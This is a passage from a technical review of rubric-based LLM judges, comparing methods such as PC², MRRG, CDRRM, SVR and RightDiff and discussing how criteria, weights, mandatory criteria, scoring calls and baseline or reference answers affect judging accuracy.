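| GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-4-mini | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o, Doubao, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 7B | 66.2 |
| The same four and Phi-4-mini | 64.5 |

The paper concludes that three models work best, that more of them add noise, and that the order of the answers in the prompt makes little difference. The last conclusion is hard to reconcile with the other two. Reordering the same three models' answers moved accuracy by 3.6 points, from 66.1% to 69.6%. That is more than the gap between two and three models (2.6 points) or between three and four (3.4 points).

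Those gaps are also overstated, because the paper's result for three models, 69.6%, is the best of the six orders, which average 67.7%. Compared with that average, using two models scores 0.7 points lower and using four scores 1.5 points lower. Using five scored lower than any order of three, so performance may really decline at that point, but the evidence is a single run of one set of five.

The choice of models seems to matter about as little. Phi-4-mini came last of the 21 models on the SCAN leaderboard, yet replacing DeepSeek-V3 with it gave the highest accuracy of all. It was also part of the weakest trio. Perhaps a bad answer sometimes helps because it contains a mistake that the judge can turn into a criterion, but chance would explain the pattern as well. The more useful result for developers is that three small open models reached 67.0%, close to the average for the three large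 ones.

Using three answers from different models instead of three from a single model raised accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7% when the judge saw no baseline answer while scoring. Comparing the single-model row with the full method's 69.6% would make this gain look twice as large, because the full method also shows the judge a baseline answer. The five-point gain is larger than the spread across orders and is probably real, although 636 pairs give only a rough estimate of its size. In the Feedbacker version, with a different judge, the same change raised accuracy from 67.9% to 74.5%.

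Using three answers from GPT-4o alone worked about as well as using no answers. Direct decomposition, which uses none, scored 61.3% in the SCAN version, slightly above the single-model variant, and 66.9% in Feedbacker, slightly below the single-model variant. Repeated samples from one model presumably share most of their content and omissions, so the judge is left comparing differences in wording.

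### What a single sample answer adds

Some of the benefit of comparing sample answers may come from simply reading them. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, tested rubrics written with and without one sample answer. Their judge scores each response separately on weighted yes-no criteria and needs no labelled pairs. In the condition with a sample answer, the model first answers the query itself, then writes the criteria with that answer in view.

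The paper's main method, Multi-Role Rubric Generation (MRRG), also uses one sample answer but asks the model for criteria five times, once each as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. Each role produces 3 to 7 criteria with weights from 1 to 3, and a program pools them and deletes exact duplicates. The experiment also included Chasing the Tail, an earlier method that refines criteria by comparing strong and varied answers.

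| Judge and test set | Query only | One sample answer | Chasing the Tail | MRRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, RewardBench 2 | 52.3 | 64.4 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, JudgeBench | 56.5 | 67.8 | 64.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, PPE | 43.3 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, RewardBench 2 | 42.3 | 54.9 | 59.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, JudgeBench | 37.1 | 47.4 | 52.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, PPE | 44.0 | 48.2 | 49.5 | 53.9 |

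(PPE combines votes from Chatbot Arena with pairs in which one answer is verifiably correct.)

With GPT-OSS-120B, writing the criteria after seeing one sample answer raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points, and comparing several answers did no better on two of the three test sets. With Qwen2.5 32B, comparing several answers was more accurate than using one on all three. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, comparing answers was 21.3% accurate on RewardBench 2, below even the 29.4% for criteria based on the query alone, perhaps because a model that small can't keep track of several long answers.

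Ties may explain why one sample answer helped so much here when three GPT-4o answers did nothing for PC². On RewardBench 2, Fu and colleagues count a success only if the right response scores strictly higher than every wrong one. Ties seem to count as failures on JudgeBench too, since each item is a pair and Qwen scores 37.1%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. A short list of yes-no items produces many ties, and a sample answer may reduce them by making the list longer or more specific. PC² has a finer scale, so it has less to gain in this way.

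The length of the list can't explain all of MRRG's lead. With the 3-billion-parameter model, asking the same generic question five times, with a sample answer, gave 43.9% on RewardBench 2 and 45.1% on JudgeBench, while using five different roles gave 51.2% and 55.1%. One of the paper's examples suggests what the roles contribute. A user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. The generic rubric rewards an answer for listing them all, while the multi-role rubric rewards it for acknowledging that this is impractical and narrowing the scope. The self-written rubric for the SQL converter lacked this kind of criterion.

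### Learning criteria from labelled pairs

PC² and MRRG leave it to a model to decide which differences are improvements. Other methods take that information from human preference labels.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of responses where the better one is already known. A large model profiles each response on the dimensions that matter for the query, such as factual accuracy, and supports each remark with quotations from the request and the response. It then writes a rubric of a few rules that explain why the preferred response won. The rubric enters the training data only if a judge using it picks the labelled winner. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 3,000 of these rubrics writes new ones after reading both candidate responses, and a judge uses them to compare the two.

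The judge was Qwen3 8B with no further training. Without a rubric, its average accuracy over the original RewardBench, RMB and RM-Bench (which tests whether style distracts a judge from content) was 76.4%. Rubrics from a generator trained without the profiling step raised it to 79.0%, and rubrics from the full method raised it to 85.8%. The difference was largest on RM-Bench, where the three figures were 74.7%, 75.0% and 86.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from setting out the differences between sample answers, with evidence, before writing any rules. The method needed little training data, averaging 85.6% with 1,000 examples and 86.0% with 12,000.

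Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics* (SVR), use labelled pairs to build a stock of criteria in advance. From about 36,600 pairs, a model proposes criteria that tell the preferred response from the rejected one, and after merging and pruning about 1,000 remain. For a new query, a small network reads the prompt and selects six of them, so the criteria are settled before the judge sees either candidate. The judge then compares responses a and b on each criterion, and a weighted sum decides between them:

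F(x, a, b) = Σ_i α_i(x) × w_i × z_i(x, a, b)

Here z_i is positive if a does better on criterion i and negative if b does, w_i is the criterion's general importance, and α_i(x) is its relevance to query x. Training adjusts w and α so that F is positive when a is the preferred response. Pairs that F ranks incorrectly, or correctly by only a small margin, go back to the rubric writer with deliberately flawed variants of the preferred answer. The writer then proposes criteria for distinctions that the existing criteria miss. In classifier theory, such borderline cases are called support vectors, hence the name.

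With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, SVR reached 82.8% on RubricBench. Self-written rubrics reached 59.0% and human ones 83.1%. Two variants show where the gain came from:

- Asking the rubric writer what makes a good response, instead of what separates these two, lowered accuracy to 73.5%.
- Giving the six selected criteria equal weight lowered it to 64.3%.

Scoring each response separately lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points, to 79.7%, so the criteria are usable in a pointwise judge. Four other judge models, which had no part in the training, scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the same criteria.

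Despite the near tie overall, on 26.8% of the pairs only one of the two sources, SVR's criteria or the human rubric, led to the right verdict, and each was right in about half of those cases. In one case, a user asked for a graduate-school application text to be polished. SVR's criteria favoured a tidy list of suggestions, but the human rubric required the revised text itself. That requirement is obvious from the query, yet a method based only on recurring contrasts can miss it.

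SVR's advantage also depends on hard pairs. Across the original RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, it averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without a rubric. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, it scored 72.4%, compared with 83.3% without a rubric.

Sun and colleagues also reproduced RRD, a method closer to PC² because it draws criteria from answers sampled from other models. It scored 57.6% on RubricBench, slightly below self-written rubrics. It beat them by about 11 points on chat questions but lost by 8 on science and mathematics and by 5 on coding. Sample answers may help most when quality depends on what an answer includes, and less when the judge must first work out which sample is correct.

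### Criteria that fit the samples too closely

Criteria written after looking at answers can include details that only happened to appear in those answers. Comparing the boiler emails turned up the heater, which is useful, but the third email also cited an English housing law. A judge could turn that into the criterion "refers to the landlord's legal duties" and then penalise good emails for users in other countries. RubricBench's annotators avoided this problem by writing their criteria from the instruction alone.

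The risk is greater if the rubric writer sees the responses that the rubric will be used to judge. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user requested an executive summary of a marketing agency's website. The preferred response was one short paragraph, and the rejected one was long, heavily formatted and cut off in mid-sentence. A judge without a rubric chose the long one. CDRRM's rubric had one rule requiring a complete summary and another forbidding headings or bullet points that the user did not request. The first rule would be fair to any response, but the second looks tailored to this pair, since plenty of good executive summaries have headings. The training procedure may encourage such rules, because it keeps rubrics that lead to the right winner whether or not they would be reasonable elsewhere.

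Shared errors are harder to catch. If all three auxiliary models assume an interest rate that the user never gave, their answers won't differ on that point, and comparing them may produce no criterion about asking for the rate. Sun and colleagues object to rubrics drawn from sampled answers because the rubrics inherit the gaps and biases of the models that wrote those answers.

Rubrics can also contain factual errors. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) write fixed, weighted rubrics for training a model by contrasting its answers with those of stronger teacher models. They want each criterion to contain the knowledge that the judge needs. A judge can easily check whether a response says that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, but to apply "gives a scientifically accurate explanation", it must work out for itself whether the explanation is correct. If the teacher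 is wrong, though, a criterion containing its error marks down every correct answer. The published results don't show how often this happens, because they cover only training, where the method raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 71.0 to 76.5 on the hard prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark.

PC² deals with part of the objection by keeping the auxiliary answers separate from the candidates. The judge can't tailor a criterion to a response it hasn't seen, and an accidental criterion should hurt the candidates roughly at random. This defence is weaker on the SCAN leaderboard, because the auxiliary models GPT-4o, Doubao and DeepSeek-V3 are among the 21 ranked models. If the leaderboard's rubrics also came from these three models, they reflect what the three tend to do well and badly, which could raise or lower those models' scores. Rebuilding some of the rubrics with other auxiliary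 models would show whether the ranking changes.

Another reply is to hide the answers while the rubric is being written. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, use this approach to produce training data for a pairwise judge:

1. A teacher model reads the query and both responses and lists their differences, with quotations. It marks each difference as material or immaterial. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for something specific.
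2. The teacher then writes the rubric from the query and the list alone, without the responses. Every criterion must correspond to a material difference and must not reveal which response is better.
3. The responses return, and the teacher compares them on each criterion without changing the rubric.
4. The teacher names a winner. A filter discards the example if the human label disagrees or if a quotation does not appear in the response.

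The label is first used in the filtering step. The judge is then trained further with a reward that multiplies two terms, one for picking the right winner and one for naming the same differences as the reference analysis, so it gets no reward for a right verdict based on the wrong reasons.

Adding the second term to the reward reduced the share of verdicts that were correct but not supported by the reference differences. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, this share was 11.5% before this stage, 21.6% after training that rewarded only the right winner, and 5.1% after training with the combined reward. On a separate set of pairs where human annotators agreed, the winner-only reward raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%, but the share of reference reasons that the judge recovered fell from 68.3% to 54.1%. With the combined reward, accuracy was 77.7% and the judge recovered 79.6% of the reasons.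 Preference accuracy alone would not have shown most of this change. However, a model wrote the reference reasons, so the test measures agreement with that model's reading of the human preferences.

Withholding the answers is only a partial safeguard. The list of differences quotes both responses, so incidental details can still get through, and the trained judge sees both responses and works in a single pass. The main ablations vary the reward but always withhold the answers, so the separate effect of withholding them is unknown. High accuracy clearly doesn't require it. RightDiff's 8-billion-parameter judge scores 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, while CDRRM, with a judge of the same size and a rubric writer that sees everything, reports 90.4% and 86.1%.

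The five methods impose different requirements on a developer:

| Method | Judging | Needs labelled pairs | What the rubric is based on for a new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC² | Pointwise | No | The query and three auxiliary answers |
| MRRG | Pointwise | No | The query and one sample answer |
| CDRRM | Pairwise | Yes | The query and both candidates |
| SVR | Pairwise, with a pointwise variant | Yes | The query and a stock of learned criteria |
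| RightDiff | Pairwise | Yes | The query and both candidates |

CDRRM and RightDiff generate a new rubric for each pair of answers, so their criteria, unlike PC²'s, can't be fixed and reused across a leaderboard.

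## Weighting the criteria and computing the score

Once the rubric exists, the judge can score responses. In PC², the judge receives the query, the list of criteria with their weights, and one response. The prompt tells it to explain how the response does on each criterion and then give a score of 1, 2 or 3, where 1 means complete failure and 3 means perfection. With scores s_i and weights w_i that sum to 100, the response's total is

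S = Σ_i w_i × s_i

The total ranges from 100, for a response that fails every criterion, to 300. A total of 200 is two-thirds of the maximum but only the midpoint of the range.

Suppose a user wants a birthday cake recipe for a party where one child has a nut allergy. Two answers both give a nut-free recipe, but only answer A includes a reminder to check the chocolate and sprinkle labels for traces of nuts. Answer B has the better recipe. The scores and both sets of weights are invented.

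| Criterion | Even weights | Top-heavy weights | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cake is safe for the allergic child | 40 | 70 | 3 | 2 |
| The quantities and baking times would work | 25 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| The steps are clear | 20 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| The cake suits a children's party | 15 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

With the even weights, A totals 120 + 50 + 40 + 15 = 225 and B totals 80 + 75 + 60 + 45 = 260. With the top-heavy weights A gets 260 and B gets 230, so the order reverses although no score has changed. The difference between the totals shows why:

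S_A − S_B = w_1 − w_2 − w_3 − 2w_4

This is −35 with the first set of weights and +30 with the second. If the last three criteria have equal weights, A wins when safety is worth more than about 57 points. Weights can change the order only when each answer is better on at least one criterion. If B had also mentioned the labels, it would have won with any positive weights.

### Adding up the scores in code

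Under the PC² prompt, the judge writes the final total itself. Having a program read the individual scores from the reply and add them up is safer. A rubric can have more than 20 items, and an arithmetic slip of two points can reverse the ranking of two responses that score 231 and 230. None of the studies discussed here measures how often judges make such slips. A judge that writes its own total might also shift it towards its overall impression of the response, which would defeat the purpose of scoring the criteria separately.

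A program can also check that every criterion has a score and that the weights sum to 100. The second check is useful because a language model wrote the weights. In *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026), models turned rubrics into Python scoring functions, and one function declared a maximum of 20 points although its parts summed to 19. Storing the individual scores also lets a developer try different weights later without calling the judge again.

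### How many criteria and how many levels

Wang and colleagues settled on 3 to 9 primary criteria after tests in the Feedbacker version. Too few criteria presumably leave out something important, while too many may make the weights less useful because the weights are whole numbers. A list of 45 items averages 2.2 points per item, which leaves little room to mark one item as much more important than another.

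In the same version, the width of the scale mattered less. Accuracy varied slightly and was better on narrower scales, which Wang and colleagues attribute to steadier scores when a judge repeats an evaluation. It is unclear which scale they then used, because the text gives 1 to 5 for all experiments but the printed prompt asks for 1 to 3 and a total of up to 300. The leaderboard in that version has totals as high as 454, which are impossible with three levels, so it must have used a wider scale. In the SCAN version, the prompt still has three levels, and the highest overall total, 242, is consistent with that. But this version omits the tests of scale and number, so the evidence for using three levels is weak.

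A wide scale also helps only if the judge uses all of it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three inexpensive LLM judges with human ratings on nine sets of responses. In one set, essays by learners of English are rated from 1 to 5 on six traits. Of the human labels, 36.3% were 4 or 5, but no judge gave those ratings more than 4.2% of the time. Rounding explains part of the gap, because nearly half of the human labels were averages midway between two levels, which the researchers rounded up. Still, a judge that almost never awards the top two levels is in effect using a three-level scale.

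### Pass-fail or graded criteria

A pass-fail criterion is simpler to judge, but it gives no partial credit and allows fewer different totals. Four equally weighted pass-fail criteria can produce only five totals, while four equally weighted three-level criteria can produce nine. Giving the pass-fail criteria unequal weights of 40, 25, 20 and 15 raises their number of possible totals from five to 14, so ties should be rarer.

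Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for rubric scoring, report results for pass-fail and graded criteria on 100 chatbot conversations. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, scores exactly matched the reference labels 87% of the time on the one pass-fail criterion, factual accuracy, and 38% to 58% of the time on the four graded criteria, which included helpfulness and naturalness. On the graded criteria, the judge was within one level of the label 85% to 93% of the time. This is weak evidence for pass-fail criteria, because factual accuracy may be easier to judge than naturalness, and it is easier to match one of two labels by chance than one of several. A language model also wrote the conversations and the reference labels.

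*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás et al., 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, has stronger-looking results. GPT-5.2 wrote pass-fail criteria for each conversation after reading three sample answers, much as in PC², and three judges then evaluated 16 chatbots. When the judges gave each response a single score from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 chatbots. With pass-fail criteria they agreed on 14, and they agreed on all 16 after a filter removed about a third of the criteria.

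The filter used verdicts from the same three judges on the same 16 chatbots, so the perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but the rise from 7 to 14 came before any filtering. Judges who agree can also share a mistake, and the study has no human labels to check them against. It doesn't compare pass-fail criteria with graded ones either, so the gain may come from having separate criteria of any kind.

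Without a direct test, the choice between yes-or-no and graded scoring is best based on the criterion. Yes or no is enough for "has fewer than 120 words", but steps can be partly clear, so a yes-or-no score for "the steps are clear" loses information.

### Who sets the weights

In PC², the model that writes the criteria also assigns their weights. Prosa uses equal weights, which are simpler. Its final score is the share of all criteria that a chatbot passes across the benchmark, so a conversation with 15 criteria counts five times as much as one with three. PC² avoids this because its weights sum to 100 for every query.

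A third option is to learn the weights from human judgments. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for a set of 1,240 student answers to four chemistry exam questions, where teaching assistants had marked pass-fail criteria and given an overall grade, but the data didn't include the points for each criterion. If y_j is student j's grade and v_ij is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, least-squares regression finds the weights that minimise

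Σ_j (y_j − Σ_i w_i × v_ij)²

The resulting weights were close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions they explained at least 98.5% of the variation in grades. The teaching assistants were almost certainly adding up points, which would explain the close fit. Human preferences between chatbot answers are unlikely to follow such a simple sum.

Regression also needs many graded answers to the same question, and here there were about 300 for each. A PC² rubric applies to a single query, which may have only two labelled responses, far too few to estimate a dozen weights. The SVR method from the previous section avoids this problem by reusing a fixed set of criteria.

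Weights need not be numbers. Xie, Gwizdz and Feng (2025), in *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step*, sorted facts into three tiers. They had noticed that judges reject good answers over minor omissions, such as a missing software release date when the user asked how a feature works. Their prompt gives the judge a model answer and distinguishes three kinds of fact in it:

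- Critical facts answer the question directly, and leaving one out seriously weakens the response.
- Supporting facts add useful context.
- Trivial facts are optional, and the judge must not penalise their absence.

The test used 192 questions about the documentation of Databricks, a data software company. A customised GPT-4o first judged the answers without the tiers and agreed with human verdicts 85.9% of the time. Five other judges then evaluated the answers again with the new prompt. Their agreement averaged 92.3%, ranging from 88.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 95.8% for Mixtral 8x7B.

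The average gain of 6.4 points can't be credited to the tiers, because the judge changed along with the prompt. Running the same five models without the tiers would have shown whether the tiers caused the gain. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval around the first figure is about plus or minus 5 points.

Among the studies discussed so far, only Sun and colleagues' work on SVR separates the benefit of weights from the benefit of criteria. Making the weights equal lowered SVR's RubricBench score by 18.5 points, but SVR learns its weights from labelled pairs, and its judge compares two responses. There is no such test for weights that a model makes up on its own. Neither version of the PC² paper includes a condition with equal weights, so nobody knows how much of PC²'s accuracy comes from the weights. A developer with stored scores and some human labels can measure the effect of weights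 without running the judge again, by recomputing the totals with equal weights.

### Criteria that no other merit can offset

A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. That is reasonable for clarity and style, but not for safety. Suppose answer C is an almond cake recipe that fails the safety criterion and is perfect otherwise. With the even weights, C totals 220, five points behind A. If A's steps were slightly less clear, A would drop to 205 and C would win.

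Raising a criterion's weight can make it mandatory, but a plain weighted sum can't make two criteria mandatory at once. If the weights sum to 100 and each criterion is scored on a three-point scale, failing criterion i completely instead of meeting it fully lowers the total by 2w_i points, and the other criteria can make up at most 2(100 − w_i). The failure is decisive only if w_i is greater than 50, and two weights can't both be greater than 50.

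A simple fix is to mark some criteria as mandatory and have the program subtract 200 from the total of any response that scores 1 on one of them. Every such response then ranks below every response that passes, and the failures keep their order among themselves. Autorubric has another way to do it, with negative weights for faults. If v_i is the value of criterion i between 0 and 1, and W⁺ is the sum of the positive weights, its score is

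score = Σ_i w_i × v_i / W⁺

with anything below 0 raised to 0. Suppose the positive weights sum to 100 and "the recipe contains nuts" has a weight of −50. A cake that is perfect apart from the nuts scores 0.5. With a weight of −100 it scores 0, as does any other cake with nuts, so a large enough penalty works as a veto.

Dhole and colleagues object that weighted lists can't express conditions, such as a rule that applies only when a patient mentions a penicillin allergy. This is a problem for a rubric used for a whole dataset, but it matters less for query-specific criteria, because the model that writes them has the query as input and can include the allergy rule only when it applies. Conditions that depend on the response are harder to handle, such as requiring a warning only if the answer recommends a certain drug.

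Their experiments don't show whether conditions work better than sums. On three sets of preference pairs, the best generated programs reached accuracies of 53%, 91% and 75%, compared with 52%, 76% and 62% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model judging by the written criteria. But the programs replaced the judge as well as the scoring rule, and they still added up the criteria with equal weights. Each accuracy reported for the programs is also the highest among nine variants.

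Mandatory criteria make the judge's mistakes more harmful. If a judge wrongly fails a good response on 10% of mandatory criteria, and the errors are independent, it will reject 27% of good responses when there are three such criteria. It therefore makes sense to make a requirement mandatory only if it is both essential and easy to check. Letting the judge decide whether a failed requirement should rule out a response is no safer, since the judges in RubricBench often favored a better explanation over a binding requirement.

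### Overlapping criteria

Using two criteria to measure the same quality doubles its influence. Suppose a rubric gives accuracy a weight of 40, completeness 30 and brevity 30, and two responses are equally brief. Response P scores 3 for accuracy and 2 for completeness, while response Q scores 2 and 3, so P wins by 10 points. If the rubric writer had instead split completeness into "covers every part of the question" and "leaves out nothing important", with a weight of 25 each, and had given accuracy 30 and brevity 20, Q would win by 20 points. Each weight looks sensible on its own, but completeness now has a total weight of 50, which nobody chose.

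The PC² prompt makes this fairly easy to do by accident, because the final list gives weights only for sub-criteria. If the model lists five sub-criteria for tone and one for accuracy, tone may end up with too many points. Dividing 100 points among the primary criteria first, then dividing each share among the sub-criteria, would reduce this problem.

Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), the method from the previous section that Sun and colleagues reproduced, removes overlap while it builds the rubric. Malaquias Junior and colleagues, who borrowed its prompts for Prosa, describe a loop that starts with a list of pass-fail criteria, splits broad criteria into finer ones, then deletes any that overlap or conflict. The loop also uses a weak model as a reference to flag criteria that seem to favor worse responses. A separate stage assigns the weights. The deletion step is important because splitting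 creates overlap. For example, "the email is complete" and "the email has all the relevant details" are likely to break down into the same items.

Prosa skips this loop and filters the finished list. It removes criteria that every chatbot passes or every chatbot fails, criteria that the two best chatbots fail and the worst one passes, and criteria whose verdict changes when the same judge repeats the evaluation. None of these filters tests for overlap. They cut the list from 12,920 criteria to 8,408, and the average gap between neighbouring chatbots grew by 47%. Most of that growth may come from the arithmetic of scoring. A criterion that every chatbot passes adds the same amount to every score, which leaves fewer of the 100 points to separate the chatbots, so removing 4,512 such criteria would by itself widen the gaps by 54%.

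Overlap can also be hard to spot from the wording. In HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot replies with human ratings, correctness and overall helpfulness sound different, but Rao and Callison-Burch note that the two ratings have a correlation of 0.94. A rubric with both would come close to counting one quality twice. Correlation alone isn't a good reason to delete a criterion, though. Strong models tend to be both accurate and clear, so scores for the two will rise together across many responses, but the rubric needs both to correctly score a response that is clear but wrong.

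### One call or one call per criterion

Sometimes the judge causes the correlation. In the halo effect, a rater's general impression influences the scores for separate qualities. Psychologists described it in human raters more than a century ago. A judge influenced by the confident style of answer B might give it a 3 for safety as well, despite the missing advice about labels, raising its total from 260 to 300. If this happens on every criterion, the weighted sum measures only the judge's overall impression.

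PC² and Prosa have the judge score all the criteria in one call, so an early impression can influence later scores. Autorubric makes a separate call for each criterion to prevent this, but bases that design on earlier research rather than its own test. Rao and Callison-Burch tested both methods in September 2026 as part of their comparison of judges. Three models scored the same 1,021 responses both ways, for about 5,000 verdicts each, and the researchers compared every verdict with a human label.

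| Judge | Accuracy gain from a single call, in points | The same without the learner essays | Cost of separate calls relative to a single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | −0.7 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 | 1.23 |

Across 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets of responses), only four showed a clear difference between a single call and separate calls. A single call was about 6 points better for Luna and Gemini on the learner essays. Separate calls were 5.3 points better for Luna on long answers to everyday questions and 4.5 points better for Gemini on HelpSteer2. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only the two essay differences remain clear.

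The judges marked the essays too harshly, and a single call made Luna and Gemini more lenient, which brought their scores closer to the human ratings. This improvement may not matter for choosing between responses, because a harsh judge that raises every score by the same amount can move closer to the human ratings while still ranking the responses in the same order.

The choice of method changed many individual verdicts. Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of the criteria when it scored them together. Repeating an identical single-call request on a smaller sample changed 13.8% of verdicts. The changes improved some verdicts and worsened others, so they mostly cancelled out in the averages. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so an update to one of the models could account for part of the difference.

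The experiment doesn't measure the halo effect directly. Human raters are prone to it too, so a judge with a similar bias could match their labels more often. The rubrics were also fairly short, averaging two to ten criteria per response depending on the set, and a judge may lose track of criteria more easily in a list of 27.

Separate calls for each criterion required 4.9 times as many requests but cost at most 1.82 times as much, because the judge has to write an explanation for every criterion whether they are scored separately or together, and two of the three providers charged less for the repeated instructions. The relative cost rises with the length of the rubric. For Gemini, it was 1.33 on the set with two criteria per response and 2.47 on the set with ten.

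Scoring all the criteria in a single call is a sensible default for a short rubric, since it is about as accurate as separate calls and costs less. A developer who suspects a halo effect can score a sample of responses both ways and check whether the criteria correlate more strongly in the single-call scores. The program that adds up the scores should also check for incomplete replies, because one failed single call can lose the verdicts for a whole rubric. With DeepSeek, five failed single-call requests lost 24 verdicts, while nine failed separate requests lost nine.

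## Scoring against a baseline answer

The three-level scale in PC² defines only its two ends. Most answers fall in between, and in every call the judge has to decide afresh how good an answer must be to earn more than a 2. It may be stricter with one answer than with the next. PC² therefore adds a baseline answer, which is one fixed answer to the query that the judge sees alongside each response it scores. In the SCAN version this step took accuracy from 64.7% to 69.6%. It works as follows:

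1. A model answers the query. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o.
2. The judge scores that answer on the rubric with the ordinary prompt, which contains no baseline.
3. For every other response, the judge receives the query, the weighted criteria, the baseline answer, the written evaluation of the baseline from step 2, and then the response.
4. The judge scores the response from 1 to 3 on each criterion, going higher where it is better than the baseline and lower where it is worse. The weighted sum works as before.

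The baseline adds two calls per query, regardless of how many models are on the leaderboard. But each later prompt is longer because it contains a second answer and a critique of it.

### What a middle score means

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot to explain to a six-year-old why the moon changes shape, and one criterion is "a six-year-old could follow it". The baseline answer correctly explains that the sun lights half of the moon and that we see different amounts of the lit half as the moon goes round the Earth. But it uses "orbit" without explaining it, so the judge gives the answer a 2 on this criterion.

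Answer P has the child turn around slowly in front of a lamp while holding an orange at arm's length. Answer Q mentions the moon's "illuminated hemisphere". A judge that sees each answer alone could reasonably give either one a 2, since both are partly suitable for a child. A judge that also sees the baseline gives P a 3 because it is easier to follow than the baseline, and Q a 1 because it is harder. A 2 now means "about as easy to follow as the baseline", which the judge can check in every call.

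The prompt is less clear about how to score criteria on which the baseline scored 1 or 3. The judge could start from the baseline's scores and move up or down, or treat 2 as "equal to the baseline" on every criterion. An example with invented weights and scores compares P with a new answer R, which is as correct as the baseline and as easy to follow as P but has no activity.

| Criterion | Weight | Baseline | P, from baseline's scores | R, from baseline's scores | P, 2 = equal | R, 2 = equal |
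|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is correct | 50 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A six-year-old could follow it | 30 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It suggests something to try at home | 20 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 100 | 230 | 300 | 260 | 250 | 230 |

P wins if the judge uses the same convention for both P and R. But the judge scores them in separate calls, and if it treats 2 as "equal" for P and starts from the baseline's scores for R, R wins 260 to 250.

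A developer can prevent this by stating in the prompt that 2 means "about as good as the baseline". Responses can then outscore the baseline on every criterion, which is impossible where the baseline already has a 3. But the totals then show only how a response compares with the baseline. If the baseline and a candidate are both wrong about the moon, for example, the candidate still scores 2 for correctness.

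### Whether the method is still pointwise

The judge now compares a candidate with a baseline answer in each call. The baseline is the same for every candidate, and the judge scores each candidate separately without comparing it with the others, so the method keeps the low compute use and consistent rankings of pointwise scoring.

Position bias is also less of a problem than in pairwise judging, where swapping the two answers can change the verdict, so researchers often run each comparison both ways. The PC² prompt always puts the baseline before the candidate, so a general tendency to favour the first or second answer affects all candidates in the same direction.

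With this method, a response's score is no longer independent of other answers. Suppose candidate A is much clearer than candidate B, but a new baseline is clearer than both. Both candidates may then get a 1 for clarity, and B can score higher overall because of a smaller advantage on another criterion. Changing the baseline can therefore reverse the order of two candidates even though neither has changed.

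### Baseline answers and reference answers

A baseline answer gives the judge a point of comparison, so it can be of any quality. A reference answer is supposed to be good or correct, and the judge uses it to check the response. The difference matters most when the answer given to the judge is wrong. Suppose that answer repeats the common misconception that the Earth's shadow causes the phases of the moon. If it is the baseline, a correct response should score higher than it, provided the judge notices the error. If it is the reference, the judge has been told to trust it and may mark the correct response down.

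Evidence on reference answers is easier to find. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,385 human-labelled pairs from five collections, using references written mostly by GPT-4o. In the pointwise test, the judge rated responses from 1 to 5. The figures are preference accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | 11 open models, no reference | 11 open models, reference | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, no reference | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, reference |
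|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 77.8 | 82.7 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 65.0 | 71.7 | 84.0 | 87.1 |
| MT-Bench | 68.4 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 75.2 |
| InstruSum | 60.8 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 72.6 |
| HREF | 67.2 | 73.1 | 79.9 | 83.9 |
| Average | 67.8 | 73.6 | 80.0 | 81.7 |

The open models gained 5.8 points on average and the two GPT models 1.7. This is consistent with the reference mainly supplying knowledge, because GPT-4o's answer can give a small model information it lacks but gives GPT-4o itself little that is new. Both groups had one of their larger gains on LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse response looks attractive but departs from the instruction. The one-point loss on LLMBar-Natural is about one pair in a set of 100.

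Part of the pointwise gain may come from the wording of the prompt, which changed along with the reference. The pairwise tests in the same paper separate the two:

- A plain prompt averaged 72.3% across the open models, and 74.0% with a reference but little guidance on using it.
- A more detailed prompt without a reference averaged 73.7%.
- The detailed prompt with a reference and explicit instructions for using it averaged 79.1%. The judge had to check facts against the reference, compare how well each response matched it, and discourage material that went beyond it.

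So pasting in another answer did little. But the instructions for references don't suit baselines, because a judge that discourages anything absent from the baseline would penalise the lamp and the orange in answer P.

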